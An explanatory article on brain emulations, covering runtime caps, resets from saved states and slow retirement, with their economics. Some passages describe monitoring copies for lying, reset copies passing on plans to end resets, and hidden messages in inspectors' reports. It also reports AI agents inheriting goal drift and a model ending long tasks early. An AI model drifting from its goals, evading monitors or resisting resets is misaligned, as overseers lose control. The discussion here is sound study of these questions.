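# Limits on the subjective lifetime of emulated minds, and retirement to slow speeds

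## Emulated minds, subjective time and three ways to limit it

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied the idea seriously. One problem they raise is that a fast enough computer could take an emulation through centuries of its own experience while a few months pass outside, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind. Some have therefore suggested limiting how long an emulation runs, how far it changes from a known state, or how fast it runs after its working life ends.

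### What an emulation is, and how close anyone has come

The usual plan begins with a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, slice it or swell it in a gel, and image it finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Software traces the wiring, and modellers then add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use. If this works, the running model starts with the person's memories, skills and temperament and develops from there.

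In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for models that produce the right outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although they call the combination biologically meaningless.

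The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Researchers have complete synapse-level maps only for small animals. The largest piece of human brain mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) pointed out that "we have not uploaded flies", after a new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system set off a wave of video-game demos in September 2026.

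Learning is the missing capability that matters most to the question of long lives. The most advanced whole-animal model, of a roundworm, keeps its synapses frozen, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026. A human emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not grow old in any sense worth regulating. If modellers included learning but got its rules slightly wrong, the memo tentatively suggests that the emulation would diverge from the original person much as people change under long-term drug use, remaining recognisably similar but with altered learning, emotions and personality. An emulation could therefore change because of its experiences or because of an error in the model, and the two might look much alike from outside.

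Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with computer parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that consciousness could vanish at one particular neuron, or fade away while the person sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers is much less sure that the result would be the same person as the original. Talk of subjective time assumes that emulations are conscious. If they are not, a subjective year is only the amount of processing a brain does in a year. People would still have reason to worry about what a very old emulation might do, but not about harming a copy by deleting it.

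### Speed, saved states and copies

The speed factor of an emulation is its subjective time, the time it experiences, divided by the objective time on the clock outside. At a factor of 1 it keeps pace with living people. At 1,000 it lives a thousand years in one of ours, so a rule that stopped it after 100 subjective years would take effect very soon:

100 subjective years ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 objective years = 36.5 days

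At a thousand times human speed, an emulation lives through a subjective century in 36.5 days, and about five and a half years in a single weekend. At a million times human speed, the century takes 53 minutes. Emulations can also run slower than humans. At a thousandth of human speed, an objective year feels like a little under nine hours.

The figure of 1,000 is roughly the typical speed in economist Robin Hanson's scenario of a society of emulations (which he calls "ems"), which assumes mature technology. For hardware like today's, the 2026 memo estimates between one and five times human speed. The model has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every processor must finish one step before any of them starts the next. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds of real time. At ten times human speed, it can take only 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes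 about 11. By the same rough estimate, one emulation would occupy some 20,000 high-end AI chips at $40,000 an hour. A century of experience at five times human speed would then take 20 years and cost about $7 billion, so most emulations would end for lack of money long before any rule ended them. Very old emulations would become a pressing problem only if speed and price both improved enormously.

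Because an emulation is software, it can also have a saved state, which is a complete record of the mind at one moment, including its wiring and the strength of every connection. By the memo's estimate, this record takes up a few petabytes (a few million gigabytes). Starting the program from a saved state produces the mind as it was at that moment, with no memory of anything later, and starting it twice produces two minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that such copies begin with the same motives and loyalties but may diverge as their experiences differ.

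When an emulated mind is copied, the total subjective time lived can exceed the age of any one copy. Suppose a laboratory scans a woman of 40, runs the emulation for ten subjective years, saves it, and starts a hundred copies that each work for one subjective year. No copy remembers more than 51 years, but her lineage, meaning all the emulations that descend from that one scan, has accumulated 110 subjective years since the scan. At a speed factor of 1,000, this takes about four days if the copies run in parallel.

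### What might go wrong with a very old mind

The longest documented human life lasted 122 years. An emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would experience 122 years in under seven weeks, and after that there is no human precedent.

Most of the concern is about two kinds of change, rigidity and value drift. Rigidity is a reduced ability to drop old habits and beliefs and adapt to new conditions. Value drift is change over time in what a mind cares about, whether or not its earlier self would approve. They are nearly opposite in one respect, since a rigid mind changes too little when the world changes and a drifting mind changes on its own, but one mind can have both. An engineer could cling to the methods of her first century and also stop caring whether her bridges are safe. Value drift isn't always bad. Sometimes a mind has learned better, and its earlier self would accept the change on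 hearing the reasons for it.

Rigidity is mainly a problem for whoever needs the work done. Drift is the more serious worry when people have entrusted an emulation with something important because of who the person was at the time of the scan. Their evidence is about the person's mind as it was that day. If they review the appointment once a year and the emulation runs at a speed factor of 1,000, it lives a thousand subjective years between reviews. The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so far from normal human life.

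The evidence may also be weak from the start, because an emulation could already differ from the person people trusted. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) treat fidelity as a matter of degree, which testers would measure by comparing the model's behaviour with the original person's across many skills. They note that if software misses synapses while tracing the brain's wiring, it could erase or distort memories.

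### Cap, reset and slow retirement

A runtime cap lets a copy run, or hold a working role, for only a set amount of subjective time. A reset ends a copy and starts a fresh one from an earlier saved state, so the new copy does not remember what happened in between. Slow retirement keeps an emulation running after its working life, at a much lower speed factor. These measures limit different quantities, though all three may sound like ways of stopping a mind from getting too old. Without any of them, an emulation running at a speed factor of 1,000 would experience 1,000 subjective years in one objective year.

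| Rule | What it limits | After one objective year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 subjective years, then a pause | Total experience | The mind lived 100 years in the first 36.5 days and has been in storage since |
| Reset every subjective month | Distance from a known state | Some 12,000 successive copies have put in 1,000 years of work, and none remembers more than a month of it |
| Career of 100 subjective years, then retirement at a thousandth of human speed | Experience per objective year | The mind lived 100 years by day 36.5 and has lived about eight hours since |
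| No limit | Nothing | One mind has 1,000 years behind it |

A cap does not return a mind to an earlier state, so if an emulation goes wrong in its twentieth year, a 100-year cap lets it run for eighty more. Frequent resets handle that case much better without reducing the total amount of experience, because the job can still go on for a thousand years in month-long pieces. However, resets rely on elapsed time as a measure of how much the mind has changed, and it is an imperfect one. An afternoon with a gifted persuader might change someone more than a dull decade would. The next reset undoes the change, but the changed copy does the work until then. Any flaw in the saved state also returns with every reset.

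Slow retirement leaves the mind as it was on its last working day, including any rigidity or drift. It also doesn't limit total experience, because a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would still live another subjective century if the computers kept running for 100,000 years. It only changes the retiree's pace relative to everyone else. At that speed, the retiree gets about nine hours of thought a year and can't follow events closely, let alone influence them.

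People could combine the measures. A reset is in effect a short cap that ends in deletion, with a replacement ready to start. An emulation that reaches a cap on its career might then retire to a slow speed.

### Whose years, and what happens at the end

Anyone setting a cap of 100 years must decide whose years to count. The obvious choice is to keep a separate clock for each copy, but they must also decide whether a new copy starts from zero or inherits the time on its predecessor's clock. In the example of the scanned woman, each of the hundred copies finishes with one year on a fresh clock, or eleven on an inherited one. Rigidity and drift would build up along a single chain of memory, so only the inherited clock tracks them.

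If the cap applies to a whole lineage, the woman's lineage has exceeded it by using 110 years, although no single mind in it has lived more than eleven years since the scan. A lineage that started a thousand copies at once would use up a 100-year allowance in 36.5 subjective days, or 53 minutes on the outside clock. This rule does little about ageing minds. It mainly limits how much work one person's copies can do, and perhaps how much influence they can have.

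The limit could also apply to a role, with the clock running only while an emulation holds a particular post, much as term limits work for human presidents. Time off would not count, and the same mind could move to another post when its term ended. Whoever writes the rule would again have to decide whether another copy from the same lineage may take over, because a successor who remembers the whole of the last term would differ little from the previous holder.

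When the time runs out, the operator might delete the copy, pause it, run it slowly, or remove it from office and let it carry on as it likes. The emulation experiences nothing during a pause or after deletion, but someone can end a pause. Deletion permanently destroys whatever the copy has learned since its last saved state, and whether it is also a death depends on what survival requires. Chalmers describes psychological theories of identity, on which a person survives through the right continuity of memories and mental states. On some versions of these theories, losing one month might count as forgetting rather than death. Removal from office is the mildest of the four options for the emulation. It does nothing about rigidity or drift, but it prevents a mind that has changed from making the decisions that people entrusted to an earlier version of it.

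The main positions in the debate differ on which of these options to use. Shulman describes copies that agree to be deleted after a limited time and are replaced by fresh copies from the same tested saved state. In Hanson's scenario, emulations work through a long career, then either end or retire to a much slower speed. A third position sets no fixed limit on subjective time, so no mind is stopped or barred from work because of its age alone.

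## The case for short terms and replacement from a saved copy

The only sure way to find out how an emulation behaves after a thousand years is to run it for a thousand years. A week is much easier to study, because testers can start the emulation from the same saved state as often as they like and give it a different week each time. This is the best reason for short terms. If operators never use a copy for longer than they have tested it, they have less need to know what centuries of experience do to a mind.

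### Test once, copy many times

Shulman's procedure starts with an emulation whose motives seem good. The operators save its state, then run copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspecting the software as it runs. If they are satisfied, they start working copies from the same saved state and replace each one after a short time. The copies "consent to deletion after a limited time" to keep their values from diverging. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism because its members will sacrifice themselves for aims they share. Many people would refuse these terms, but the procedure needs only a few people who would accept.

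Short terms also make thorough testing practical. A thousand trial runs of a one-week term take about 19 subjective years in total, compared with 100,000 for a 100-year career. Shulman returned to the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for very long periods. They imagine examining a human emulation through thousands of separate conversations, some under heavy stress or simulated drugs, while software monitors its neural activity for signs of lying. No copy would remember the other conversations, so none could learn from them how to pass. They also warn that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds.

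Even this much testing covers only the kinds of week that the testers thought to simulate. A copy that spends its week in a real crisis of some new kind is, from the first day, in conditions that the tests did not cover.

Operators might also prefer short terms because they are more profitable. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. Shulman suggests saving an emulation at its peak, starting a copy from that state whenever a short task comes up, and deleting the copy afterwards. For tasks under about an hour, this might multiply productivity several times. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects copies like these, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work in an emulation economy. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, and that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective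 minutes. So short-lived copies might become common even if nobody worried about their values.

### Officials, police and inspectors

Shulman applies the method to jobs that give people power over others. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to fill its army, civil service and police, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before the copy's political views could change. It could also assign one copy to watch each resident. Shulman suggests such a force could stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction, or enforce rules on copying and experimenting with emulations.

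A more unusual use of resets is in treaty inspection. Two countries that distrust each other could each contribute copies from their own lineage to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside tamper-resistant software whose code anyone could read, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would have to be public, and too short to contain hidden messages. Regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors had seen, so a country could let them in without helping a rival plan an attack. Resets would be useful for this purpose even if emulated minds never drifted.

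Hanson describes similar uses within a country. Police spurs could search private records and report only the crimes they found. If one emulation wanted to convince another that secret evidence supported its case, a copy of each could study the evidence together inside a sealed "safe", and only a yes or no would come out.

The method preserves bad values just as well as good ones. Shulman warns that a force that could protect a liberal democratic constitution could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators depend on human officers, who may lose faith in them and who eventually grow old and hand over to others. A police force that restarts every week from the same loyal state has neither weakness. Testing doesn't help, because the dictator's testers would check for loyalty to the dictator.

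### Which work suits a short term

Suppose a laboratory gives ten copies of a researcher one theorem each, and a subjective week to return a proof or a counterexample. A second laboratory asks one copy of the same researcher to reflect on morality for ten thousand years, and promises to do whatever it recommends. Both laboratories are delegating thinking to emulations, but the first request seems much safer.

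How far an emulation's work can be trusted depends partly on how long it spends thinking, and ten thousand years is more than half a million weeks. It also depends on the problem. A mathematician can finish a proof without changing what she cares about, whereas someone who reflects on morality is looking for reasons to change. How much the emulation can send back matters too. A proof leaves little room for persuasion, and a computer can check it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Nobody has a comparable check for a moral theory. If its conclusions shock the people who asked for it, the copy may have gone wrong or may have learned something they haven't.

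Most real jobs lie somewhere between these two, so no single length of term would suit them all.

Cutting a long task into short terms does not always make it safe, because what the copies pass to each other matters as much as how long each one runs. The second laboratory could hire half a million copies for a week each and let each one read its predecessor's conclusions about morality. No copy would run more than a week past the tested state, but the line of thought would still continue for ten thousand years.

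### What the notes can carry

In an extreme hypothetical version of the scheme, operators scan a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability, run the emulation at enormous speed, and give it the job of taking charge of the world and making advanced AI safe. After every subjective hour, they reset it to its original state. Each copy can leave its successor only a virtual book or library. At a speed factor of 1,000, each subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds of real time, so a single day uses 24,000 copies.

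A stable person's values are unlikely to change much in a quiet hour, so most of the difficulty moves to the library. Suppose that each hour of work produces notes that take a minute to read. Once the copies have done 60 hours of work between them, reading the notes takes the whole hour, and no later copy can add anything. The limit for any such chain is

most work the chain can accumulate = length of term ÷ hours of reading per hour of work

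A term of 40 working hours raises the limit to 2,400 hours. Shorter notes would raise it too, but whoever shortens them has to guess what later copies will need.

A more ordinary project might occupy one continuous copy for 50 subjective weeks, or 250 working days. Suppose a manager gives it to 50 successive one-week copies instead. Each copy after the first spends a day reading notes, and each copy before the last spends half a day writing them. Reading takes 49 days and writing takes 24.5, which leaves 176.5 of the 250 days for the project. Finishing it would take 71 copies. At a speed factor of 1,000, the work would take about 12 objective hours instead of 8.4 and cost 42 per cent more. That could be a reasonable price for a sensitive post, and the manager might recover part of it because every copy starts fresh.

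One day of reading is optimistic, though. If the notes from each hour of work take a minute to read, the fiftieth copy would face 23 hours of reading, so the one-day figure assumes that somebody has already cut the notes to about a third. Notes can hold results, working code, failed attempts and a list of next steps. They are much worse at passing on the feel for a problem that someone builds up over months, or a client's trust.

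*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each taking over the notes and code of earlier players. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but solved only four. One participant recalls opening a ten-page document and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. A chain of 41 players failed on one puzzle, probably because of a single wrong line of code that none of them found in the time they had. Turns went best when the notes gave a clear next step that a player could take without understanding the whole problem.

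The failures are only weak evidence against week-long terms. Ten minutes is very short, the players were new to the format, and much of their effort went into puzzles that only a few people touched. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Copies of one person would also follow each other's notes more easily than strangers do. But they would share blind spots, so a mistake that one overlooked might get past all the others.

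Developers of AI agents already use resets, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it neared this limit. Its engineers responded by stopping the agent and starting a fresh one with a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets had become "dead weight". A reset is worth its drawbacks only if running longer does some harm, and nobody knows whether that harm would take a week or a century to appear in an emulation.

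The same engineers found that summaries can fail because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. They now keep a complete log outside the model and let the agent look things up in it. A fresh emulation could similarly start with a short guide and search the archive when it needs to. That would get around much of the reading limit, but it would expose the copy to everything its predecessors wrote.

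### When the notes persuade

Some of the notes that copies leave for their replacements could be persuasive. Suppose a copy talks itself out of one of its principles on Thursday and writes down the argument. Its replacement on Monday starts from the state that the testers approved, but that is almost the same mind that found the argument convincing. The copy that wrote the notes also knows better than anyone what would persuade the reader. A copy that had come to resent the resets could pass on a plan for ending them in its notes.

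AI agents have shown a related weakness. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit, then sent them messages pressing them to favour low emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its instructions, while newer models from 2025 kept to theirs over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini and gave them the full record of its drift. Several then drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal. In a longer test in which the goal changed partway through, most of the models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the wrong shares they had inherited.

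Language models tend to continue patterns in their text, while a person reading a predecessor's notes might be more critical. The inherited shares may be the better parallel, because a fresh emulation would also take over a changed predecessor's promises, half-finished plans and choice of staff, and would have only a few days to decide which to undo.

Operators could restrict the notes to things that others can check, such as proofs, code and measurements. That suits the theorem-provers but not a judge or a diplomat, whose successors need to know the reasons for a decision. For harder cases, *AGI and Lock-in* describes a useful test in which operators start several fresh copies and give them the same evidence and arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the merits is influencing them. The test would miss a bad argument that convinces this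 particular mind in any order.

### Skills that cannot be merged

Another objection would hold even if no copy ever drifted. Hanson (2011) argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a central emulation that allows only brief copies of itself could lose much of its capacity for innovation. Suppose one copy of an engineer spends ten years on bridges and another spends ten years on tunnels. Each learns things that no document fully captures, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one engineer with both sets of skills. Operators who return to the original lose both sets, and the copy that is best across all their work may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

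The strength of this objection depends on how well people understand emulated brains. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that they can copy a mind and make small adjustments to it, but can't usefully reorganise it. If they learned to transfer a skill from one copy to another, the objection would be much weaker.

Hanson also doubts that a mind's values are separate from the rest of it. If they are not, minds that adapt to different work may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could be expensive. He thinks ordinary contracts and property rights would cost less and achieve most of the cooperation Shulman wants, particularly since an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists.

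Shulman's paper already had a partial answer. When a job takes longer to learn than a short term allows, the operators can let one copy learn it, save a new snapshot of that copy, and start the short-lived workers from that snapshot. The workers then remember the background instead of having to read about it. In the 50-week project, one copy might study the problem for eight weeks, and then 42 copies of it would each work on one part for a week.

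| Arrangement | Subjective weeks of running time | Subjective weeks until the work is done | Furthest any copy gets from the tested state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous copy | 50 | 50 | 50 weeks |
| One-week copies with notes | 71 | 71 | 1 week |
| Eight weeks of study, then 42 copies at once | 50 | 9 | 9 weeks |

The last row assumes that the project divides neatly into 42 parts and that combining the results takes no time, which is true of few projects. When each step depends on the one before, the operators would have to take a new snapshot every week and start the next copy from it, which would again amount to running one continuous worker with pauses.

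Snapshots spare new copies from repeating the reading, and they also preserve the bridge engineer and the tunnel engineer as two separate states. Shulman describes improving such states over time by training thousands of copies with different methods and building the next generation from those that do best. Hanson's objection then applies only to combining skills in one mind. He accepts that many workers in the same trade would be copies of one highly trained emulation, so he and Shulman are closer on this than their exchange suggests. However, an organisation that keeps a specialist for every trade must test hundreds of minds that have learned different things, rather than just one.

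Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". They would let researchers think for as long as a problem requires, while copies that have spent much less time on it approve every new idea or design. The supervisors have to understand an idea to approve it, which brings back the reading problem, and the idea might change them too. If even a few supervisors noticed this happening, they could raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset.

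Short terms also do not stop the saved state from ageing. Suppose an organisation adopts the best of its one-year copies as its new master state every year. After a century, each new copy remembers a hundred years of work, although no copy has run for more than a year. Testers who compared each master only with the previous one could approve a hundred small changes that add up to a large one. But they could still start a copy of the original saved state and ask what it thinks of the current master.

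## The case for long careers followed by slow retirement

An emulated engineer who stays in her job doesn't have to learn it from a predecessor's notes. In her sixtieth year of work she still remembers the bridge that nearly failed in her third, and she has a feel for the work that a fresh copy would lack. A long career keeps that experience in use while it is useful. When her career ends, she can run at a slower speed and go on living for a tiny fraction of what she cost at work, so her employer doesn't have to either delete her or keep paying to run her at full speed when it no longer needs her.

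Hanson describes this arrangement in *The Age of Em* as a forecast, not as a safety recommendation. In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he lists competitive, lightly regulated markets among his simplifying assumptions. Workers in his scenario retire when employers can get better workers for the same money.

### A career of about a century

People today are most productive at around 40 to 50. Hanson expects emulations to peak later, at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries depending on the job, and he expects most working emulations to be near that peak. After that, he thinks they become too set in their ways to compete. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he estimated that emulations other than short-lived spurs would have perhaps one subjective century of useful work.

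Some of his evidence comes from human careers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which painters who work by experiment do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a concept do theirs at 24 to 34. That supports the idea that the age at which people peak depends on the kind of work. But every painter had an ageing body and none worked to 150, so the figure of a few centuries is a guess.

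The length of a career also depends on how fast the world changes. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double in size about once a month, and a month lasts 83 subjective years at a speed factor of 1,000. On The Jim Rutt Show he rounds this to a century and says that minds would become too fragile to compete at about that age. At that speed, the economy would double 1.2 times during a career of 100 subjective years, compared with 2.7 times during a 40-year career today, if the world economy doubles every 15 years. At a speed factor of 100, however, the same 100-year career would take one objective year and span twelve doublings.

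This is one reason Hanson settles on a typical speed of 1,000. Slower workers' jobs would change soon after they trained for them, while faster workers would have to live closer together to talk without noticeable delays. The century-long career therefore depends partly on his growth estimate. If the economy doubled once a year, a 100-year career at the same speed would span only a tenth of a doubling. Changes in the job would seldom force anyone out, and workers would retire only if their minds had declined.

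Even a small decline might be enough to end a career. Suppose two copies of an accountant run at the same speed and cost the same, but the one with 120 years of experience takes five per cent longer over each set of accounts. A firm with human employees might not notice the difference, but an employer who can start any number of younger copies has no reason to keep the older one at the same wage. The older copy can't accept much less, because wages in Hanson's scenario are already close to the cost of the hardware.

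### If a rule sets the date

Employers in this market judge workers by their output. If a fund manager gradually stops caring about her clients but earns higher returns, she may keep her job, while an honest colleague who has become slightly slower loses his. A rule that retired everyone after 100 subjective years would remove them both. It would not measure their values, but it would limit how long the first manager could keep changing at work.

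Competition is also weakest in some of the most powerful jobs. A head of state does not lose office because a younger copy could do the work five per cent faster, and the sole owner of a company can keep the top job for as long as the company survives. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations than among people, partly because leaders can run faster than everyone else. A ruler whose values had drifted could do more harm than almost any other worker, yet competition might never force that ruler to retire, so a safety rule would make the most difference in jobs like this.

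In ordinary jobs, a limit on subjective lifetime would often do little harm, because operators could have a trained copy ready on the day a worker leaves. The employer would still lose what that worker had learned on the job. This knowledge may be very little for a payroll clerk, but it may be most of the worker's value for a judge or the head of a research programme.

A rule that retires a worker at the height of her ability also gives her and her employer a reason to look for a way around it, because both lose by obeying. Employers have no such reason when the market retires a worker, because by then none will pay enough to keep her at full speed.

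### What a slow year costs

An emulated brain consists of a huge number of small calculations that can run side by side. With twice as many processors, it can run about twice as fast. One set of processors can also take turns running a thousand slow minds. Hanson expects cost to be proportional to speed at least from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed:

cost per objective year = speed factor × cost of a year at human speed

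An emulation's experience, like its running cost, is proportional to its speed, so a subjective year costs the same at every speed in this range. A retiree who slows to one per cent of her working speed pays one per cent of her former bill but has one per cent as much experience, so slowing down does not let her buy more subjective life with a fixed sum.

Slow retirement can cost so little that the investment returns on modest savings cover it. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation with $10, in a world where a year at human speed costs $100. If the $10 earns one per cent a year, the ten cents of interest pays for running at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. The emulation would experience about a week every twenty years.

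Hanson's growth rate makes retirement far cheaper. The savings needed for an indefinite retirement are

savings = running cost per objective year ÷ return per objective year

If investments double every month, their continuous rate of return is 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 a year. A retiree who spends the income as it arrives therefore receives about 8.3 units a year for every unit saved. If running at human speed costs 1 unit per objective year, she needs savings of 1 ÷ 8.3 = 0.12 units, which would buy only 44 days at that speed if spent directly. A worker could save that much by setting aside about 0.12 per cent of her running costs over a 100-year career.

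To retire at her working speed of 1,000, she would need 120 units, more than it costs to run her for her entire career. The table uses the same rate of return and leaves out the cost of storage. It assumes that the emulation era lasts two objective years, since Hanson expects it to last only a year or two.

| Retirement speed | Savings needed, as the subjective time they would buy directly | Experience in two objective years |
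|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed | 120 years | 2,000 years |
| Human speed | 44 days | 2 years |
| A thousandth of human speed | 63 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| A millionth of human speed | 4 seconds | About 1 minute |

The same figures show why a spur might retire to a much slower speed than a career worker. Retiring a spur at human speed after one hour of work would cost more than a thousand times as much as the work. Retiring it at a thousandth of human speed would roughly double the cost of the job, and retiring it at a millionth would add about 0.1 per cent.

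Copies can also pool their savings. Slate Star Codex describes thousands of copies doing this, after which all but one, chosen at random, disappear. If a thousand copies each have 0.12 units, the survivor has the 120 units needed to retire at full working speed. The same money could instead let all thousand live at human speed. Both plans provide a total of 1,000 subjective years per objective year, so the lottery changes only how those years are distributed among the copies.

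### How much depends on monthly doubling

With returns this high, small differences in savings matter a great deal. A retiree with 0.11 units who runs at human speed will exhaust her savings in about three and a half months, but at 91 per cent of human speed she could continue indefinitely. A retiree who starts with 0.24 units, twice the minimum, will have about 490 units after a year.

The calculation assumes that retirees' investments grow as fast as the economy and that the price of computing stays level. It also depends on a very uncertain growth forecast, which Hanson bases on how long factories take to make their own mass in new machinery and on past jumps in growth. He estimates that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every thousand, and ours every fifteen. He therefore has only two past jumps from which to predict the size of the next. A review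 published by Econlib (2016) objects that a claim as large as monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence.

Slow retirement could still work with much lower growth, because monthly doubling mainly affects how fast a retiree can afford to live. If investments doubled every fifteen years, a human-speed retirement would require about 21.6 units, or more than a fifth of what it costs to run a worker for a 100-year career. Few workers on subsistence wages could save that much. But a retirement at a thousandth of human speed would require only enough savings to pay for about eight days of running at human speed.

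### The slowest speed worth paying for

Slowing down stops saving much money once storage becomes a large part of the bill. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains this by comparing two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing power, but both need about the same amount of memory to hold the contents of their brains. The full cost is therefore

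cost per objective year = speed factor × cost of computing at human speed + cost of storage

The base speed is the speed at which the two parts of the bill are equal. An emulation running at ten times the base speed cuts its bill by 45 per cent if it halves its speed. Halving saves 25 per cent at the base speed and less than 5 per cent at a tenth of the base speed.

Grace's project, AI Impacts, estimated how much memory and computing a brain needs. Hanson combined these estimates with current prices and put the base speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A retiree who had been running at that middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year. Grace writes, "At these rates, immortality looks a lot like dying." If the emulation economy lasted a thousand years, a retiree at the middle speed would experience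 about three seconds of it.

The top and bottom of this range differ by a factor of a hundred million. In the comments on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about base speed, one reader called guesses this wide closer to philosophy than to science or engineering. Another said that the ratio between processing and memory in real machines had been changing, which could move the base speed. Someone replied that the ratio had been roughly constant for sixty years.

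The estimates in the 2026 memo suggest a much higher base speed. If a saved state takes up three petabytes and archive storage costs $1 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $4 an hour. The memo's figure for hardware that runs one emulation at one to five times human speed is $40,000 an hour. That puts the base speed between a ten-thousandth and a two-thousandth of human speed.

A base speed that high would matter little to someone retiring at human speed, but it would matter a lot for spurs. Even with monthly doubling, the savings needed just to store a spur indefinitely would add roughly 10 to 50 per cent to the cost of an hour's work. Operators could reduce this added cost by storing only the differences between the spur and its original.

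### A retiree's life

A retiree does not have to feel poor. Comfortable virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain, and emulations in Hanson's scenario suffer no physical hunger or sickness. Teams often retire together, so a retiree could keep her friends if they all chose the same speed. At human speed, she could also live among biological people, who would seem to move and talk normally. However, a review from Econlib (2016) argues that Hanson overstates the quality of emulated lives in general.

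Contact between retirees and workers would be difficult. If a human-speed retiree takes five seconds to answer a question, a colleague running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of 83 minutes. If the retiree runs at a thousandth of human speed, the wait is 58 days. In his Overcoming Bias post *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts because they are set in their ways, have little influence and are slow to respond. They may watch and judge the working world, but workers might have to switch to a special view to see them. Hanson thinks workers would usually be wise to ignore them.

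The world also changes much faster for the retiree than it did during her career, when the economy doubled once in 83 years of her experience. At human speed it doubles every month, and at a thousandth of human speed every 44 minutes. If she sleeps for eight hours at that slower speed, the economy is about two thousand times larger when she wakes. If Hanson is right that old minds adapt badly, retirement exposes them to faster change when they are least able to handle it. A quiet virtual village could shield them from most of this change, provided they didn't mind losing touch with everything outside.

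### What could end a retirement early

A slow retirement can last no longer than the civilisation that keeps the computers running. If a collapse is equally likely at any moment and comes after two objective years on average, a retiree at human speed can expect two more years of experience, while one at a thousandth of human speed can expect only 17.5 hours. Slate Star Codex describes a scenario in which someone destroys the data centres in a war after a slow retiree has lived only a couple of subjective minutes.

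The retiree might still prefer to run slowly at first. In this example, her savings double each month, while the chance of a collapse in any one month is about four per cent. She could therefore expect to afford far more life later by waiting, if the law continued to protect her property.

That protection would have to last a long subjective time. Workers at a speed factor of 1,000 experience 2,000 years in two objective years, enough for twenty successive careers, and few if any human financial arrangements have lasted that long. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 under terms that ran for 200 years, and both cities eventually received it. Workers at that speed would experience 200 years in 73 objective days.

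Hanson replies that robbing retirees would threaten institutions that everyone uses. In a talk on the book, he notes that we don't kill our own retirees and take their savings. He thinks affection for them is only part of the reason, because workers rely on the same laws to protect their own property. In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, he reports making a similar argument to an audience of retired people. A commenter objected that robots could easily unite against humans because the two groups are so obviously different.

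Differences in speed would be obvious too. But every worker who hopes to retire will one day be slow, and emulations can often see their own future in older copies of themselves, so they would have a more personal reason to protect retirees than robots would have to protect humans. This reason would be weaker among workers who expected to end rather than retire.

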